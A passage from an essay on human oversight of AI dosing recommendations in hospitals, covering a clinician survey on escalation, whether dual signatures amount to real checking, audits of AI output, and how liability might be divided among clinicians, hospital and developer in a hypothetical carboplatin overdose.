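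Respondents also rated how safe two agents were compared with one that never passes cases on. On a five-point scale where 3 meant "about the same", an agent with calibrated confidence averaged 3.7 and an uncalibrated one 2.1. Respondents apparently thought a badly calibrated safeguard was worse than none. Passing on even a random share of cases should let fewer errors through than passing on none, unless people trusted the safeguard and became less careful. The survey did not ask respondents for their reasons.

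No single answer on who should set the threshold received a majority. A combined 59.5 percent of respondents chose organisation-level bodies, which included regulators, independent clinical boards and panels with patient representatives, while 5.3 percent chose AI companies. The other options included the hospital and the clinician who would review the case.

The hospital should probably have a say, because the review times and catch rates in the cost formula vary from place to place. A regulator could set the testing method and a minimum standard, and let each hospital work out its own figure.

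What respondents wanted to see after an escalation depended on why the AI was uncertain. If several drugs were reasonable, 71.0 percent wanted a summary of the options with relative confidence values, and 15.3 percent wanted only the patient's clinical data. If the AI's training data included few similar patients, 36.9 percent wanted the summary and 46.9 percent wanted only the clinical data. The willingness of nearly half to work without the AI's suggestion in the second case gives some support for hiding it from a second signer, though the survey did not ask about second signers.

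LaRocco and colleagues recruited by email list, and most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system. Clinicians with strong views may have been more likely to answer, and the researchers expect some negative bias. The survey asked only about escalation at low confidence, so it provides some support for the first trigger but none for requiring a second signature when confidence is high. It cannot show whether either trigger reduces errors because it measured only opinions.

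### Does a signature make oversight real?

People who favour named signatures argue that signing gives someone the duty and the authority to stop a bad recommendation. Rattan (2025), in *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?*, sets out the usual reasoning that clinicians bring judgement, context and accountability. Rattan advises Medical Protection, an organisation that supports and defends doctors, and its framework calls for clinicians to document AI-assisted decisions and the reasons for them. If a dose harms a patient, such a record can show who accepted the dose, what data they saw and whether they changed the AI's draft, and can help the hospital find where the process failed.

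A signature alone doesn't show whether the signer checked independently. Nurses in the Sydney children's hospital did most of the required double checks, but hardly ever independently. For the carboplatin dose, a log of what each signer calculated before seeing the other's answer would be better evidence that two people had checked it.

W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that current oversight of medical AI depends too heavily on individual clinicians, most of whom lack the time or expertise to evaluate it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. One of his examples is an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned features of the first hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A radiologist looking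 at one X-ray could hardly have discovered that, and a second radiologist would have had the same difficulty.

The two sides are partly talking about different errors. A pharmacist can find a newer kidney result in the patient's record, so it is fair to ask him to look for one. But he cannot tell from one patient that a model works worse in his hospital or for a particular ethnic group. That takes an audit of many cases, which the developer or hospital is much better placed to do. If a hospital relied on signatures to catch both kinds of error, it would be asking its staff to vouch for something they cannot check.

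Giorgetti and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinic that introduces an AI shown in studies to outperform humans. The clinic tells physicians to review the AI's output instead of assessing patients fully, and gives them more patients because reviewing is supposed to be quick. Soon the physicians have time only to accept the AI's suggestions. If one of those suggestions harms a patient, they may still take much of the blame. Giorgetti and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for someone in this position, who absorbs liability that should fall partly on the developer or the hospital.

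Rattan worries instead that clinicians could become the less reliable part of the process as AI improves. The better the AI, the more likely a signer's refusal is to be a false veto. Rattan does not think AI has reached this point in general and still considers clinicians essential.

In the short term, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited roles, with training and support. In the long term, he wants regulators to test AI as a tool that can work with little clinician oversight, and experts to audit random samples of its output. Audits are better than signatures at finding patterns of error, but they do little for patients whose doses aren't sampled. If auditors reviewed a random 2 percent of doses before they were given, about 98 percent of the wrong doses would go unreviewed. A hospital could reasonably rely on audits for appointment reminders but require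 signatures for chemotherapy.

### How two signers might share liability

None of the legal commentary discussed here cites a court ruling on how to divide liability between two clinicians who approved the same wrong AI recommendation. Hospitals should treat the question as open and get local legal advice.

Giorgetti and colleagues explain that, under general malpractice principles, liability usually depends on fault, meaning that a clinician's conduct fell below the accepted standard of care. Several parties can be liable in one case, and a court may divide responsibility among them. Two signatories would therefore not automatically split liability equally.

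Suppose the carboplatin patient gets 425 mg and is badly hurt. If the pharmacist signed without calculating anything, he and the oncologist could both be at fault. If he calculated carefully but the software never showed him the new kidney result, the case against the hospital or the developer would be stronger. The hospital might also be at fault for letting the software accept results up to 28 days old.

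How much each party pays depends on local law. Suppose a court awards the patient $1 million and assigns 40 percent of the responsibility to the oncologist, 20 percent to the pharmacist, 30 percent to the hospital and 10 percent to the developer. Under joint and several liability, the patient could collect the full sum from the hospital, which would then have to recover $700,000 from the others. Where each party owes only its share, the patient would lose $100,000 if the developer could not pay. An employer or insurer often pays on a clinician's behalf.

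LaRocco and colleagues asked respondents to rate responsibility for a serious drug reaction from 0 to 5. The average rating for the AI company, the regulator and the health system was higher than the average for the clinician and the patient. But patients got the lowest rating in every scenario, which pulled down the average for individuals, so the comparison does not show that respondents blamed the clinician less than the company.

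When a clinician had reviewed and agreed with the AI, respondents held the clinician 0.16 points less responsible if the AI had been highly confident. The difference was small, and the result was exploratory. If signers feel the same way about their own decisions, they might check confident advice less carefully, but the survey did not test that.

Liability could also affect how people use a second signature. A pharmacist who expects blame for approving a wrong dose, but not for delaying a right one, has a reason to refuse whenever he is unsure, which would increase false vetoes. The oncologist may check less carefully if she thinks the pharmacist will share the blame. No study discussed here has measured either effect for AI recommendations.

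Palmieri and colleagues note that courts may consider guidance from reputable organisations when deciding what counts as reasonable care. A physician could cite the Joint Commission guidance to argue that testing the AI was the hospital's job. A patient's lawyer might cite a hospital's dual-signature policy if staff routinely signed without checking, so adopting a policy that staff have no time to follow creates a legal risk for the hospital.

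Price's suggestion of clear and limited roles would help here. For carboplatin, the policy could make the oncologist responsible for the choice of drug and the target exposure, and the pharmacist responsible for the calculation and for checking the date of the kidney result. The hospital would be responsible for the software's settings and for testing the AI. A court might not follow this division, but both signers would know what they were expected to check.
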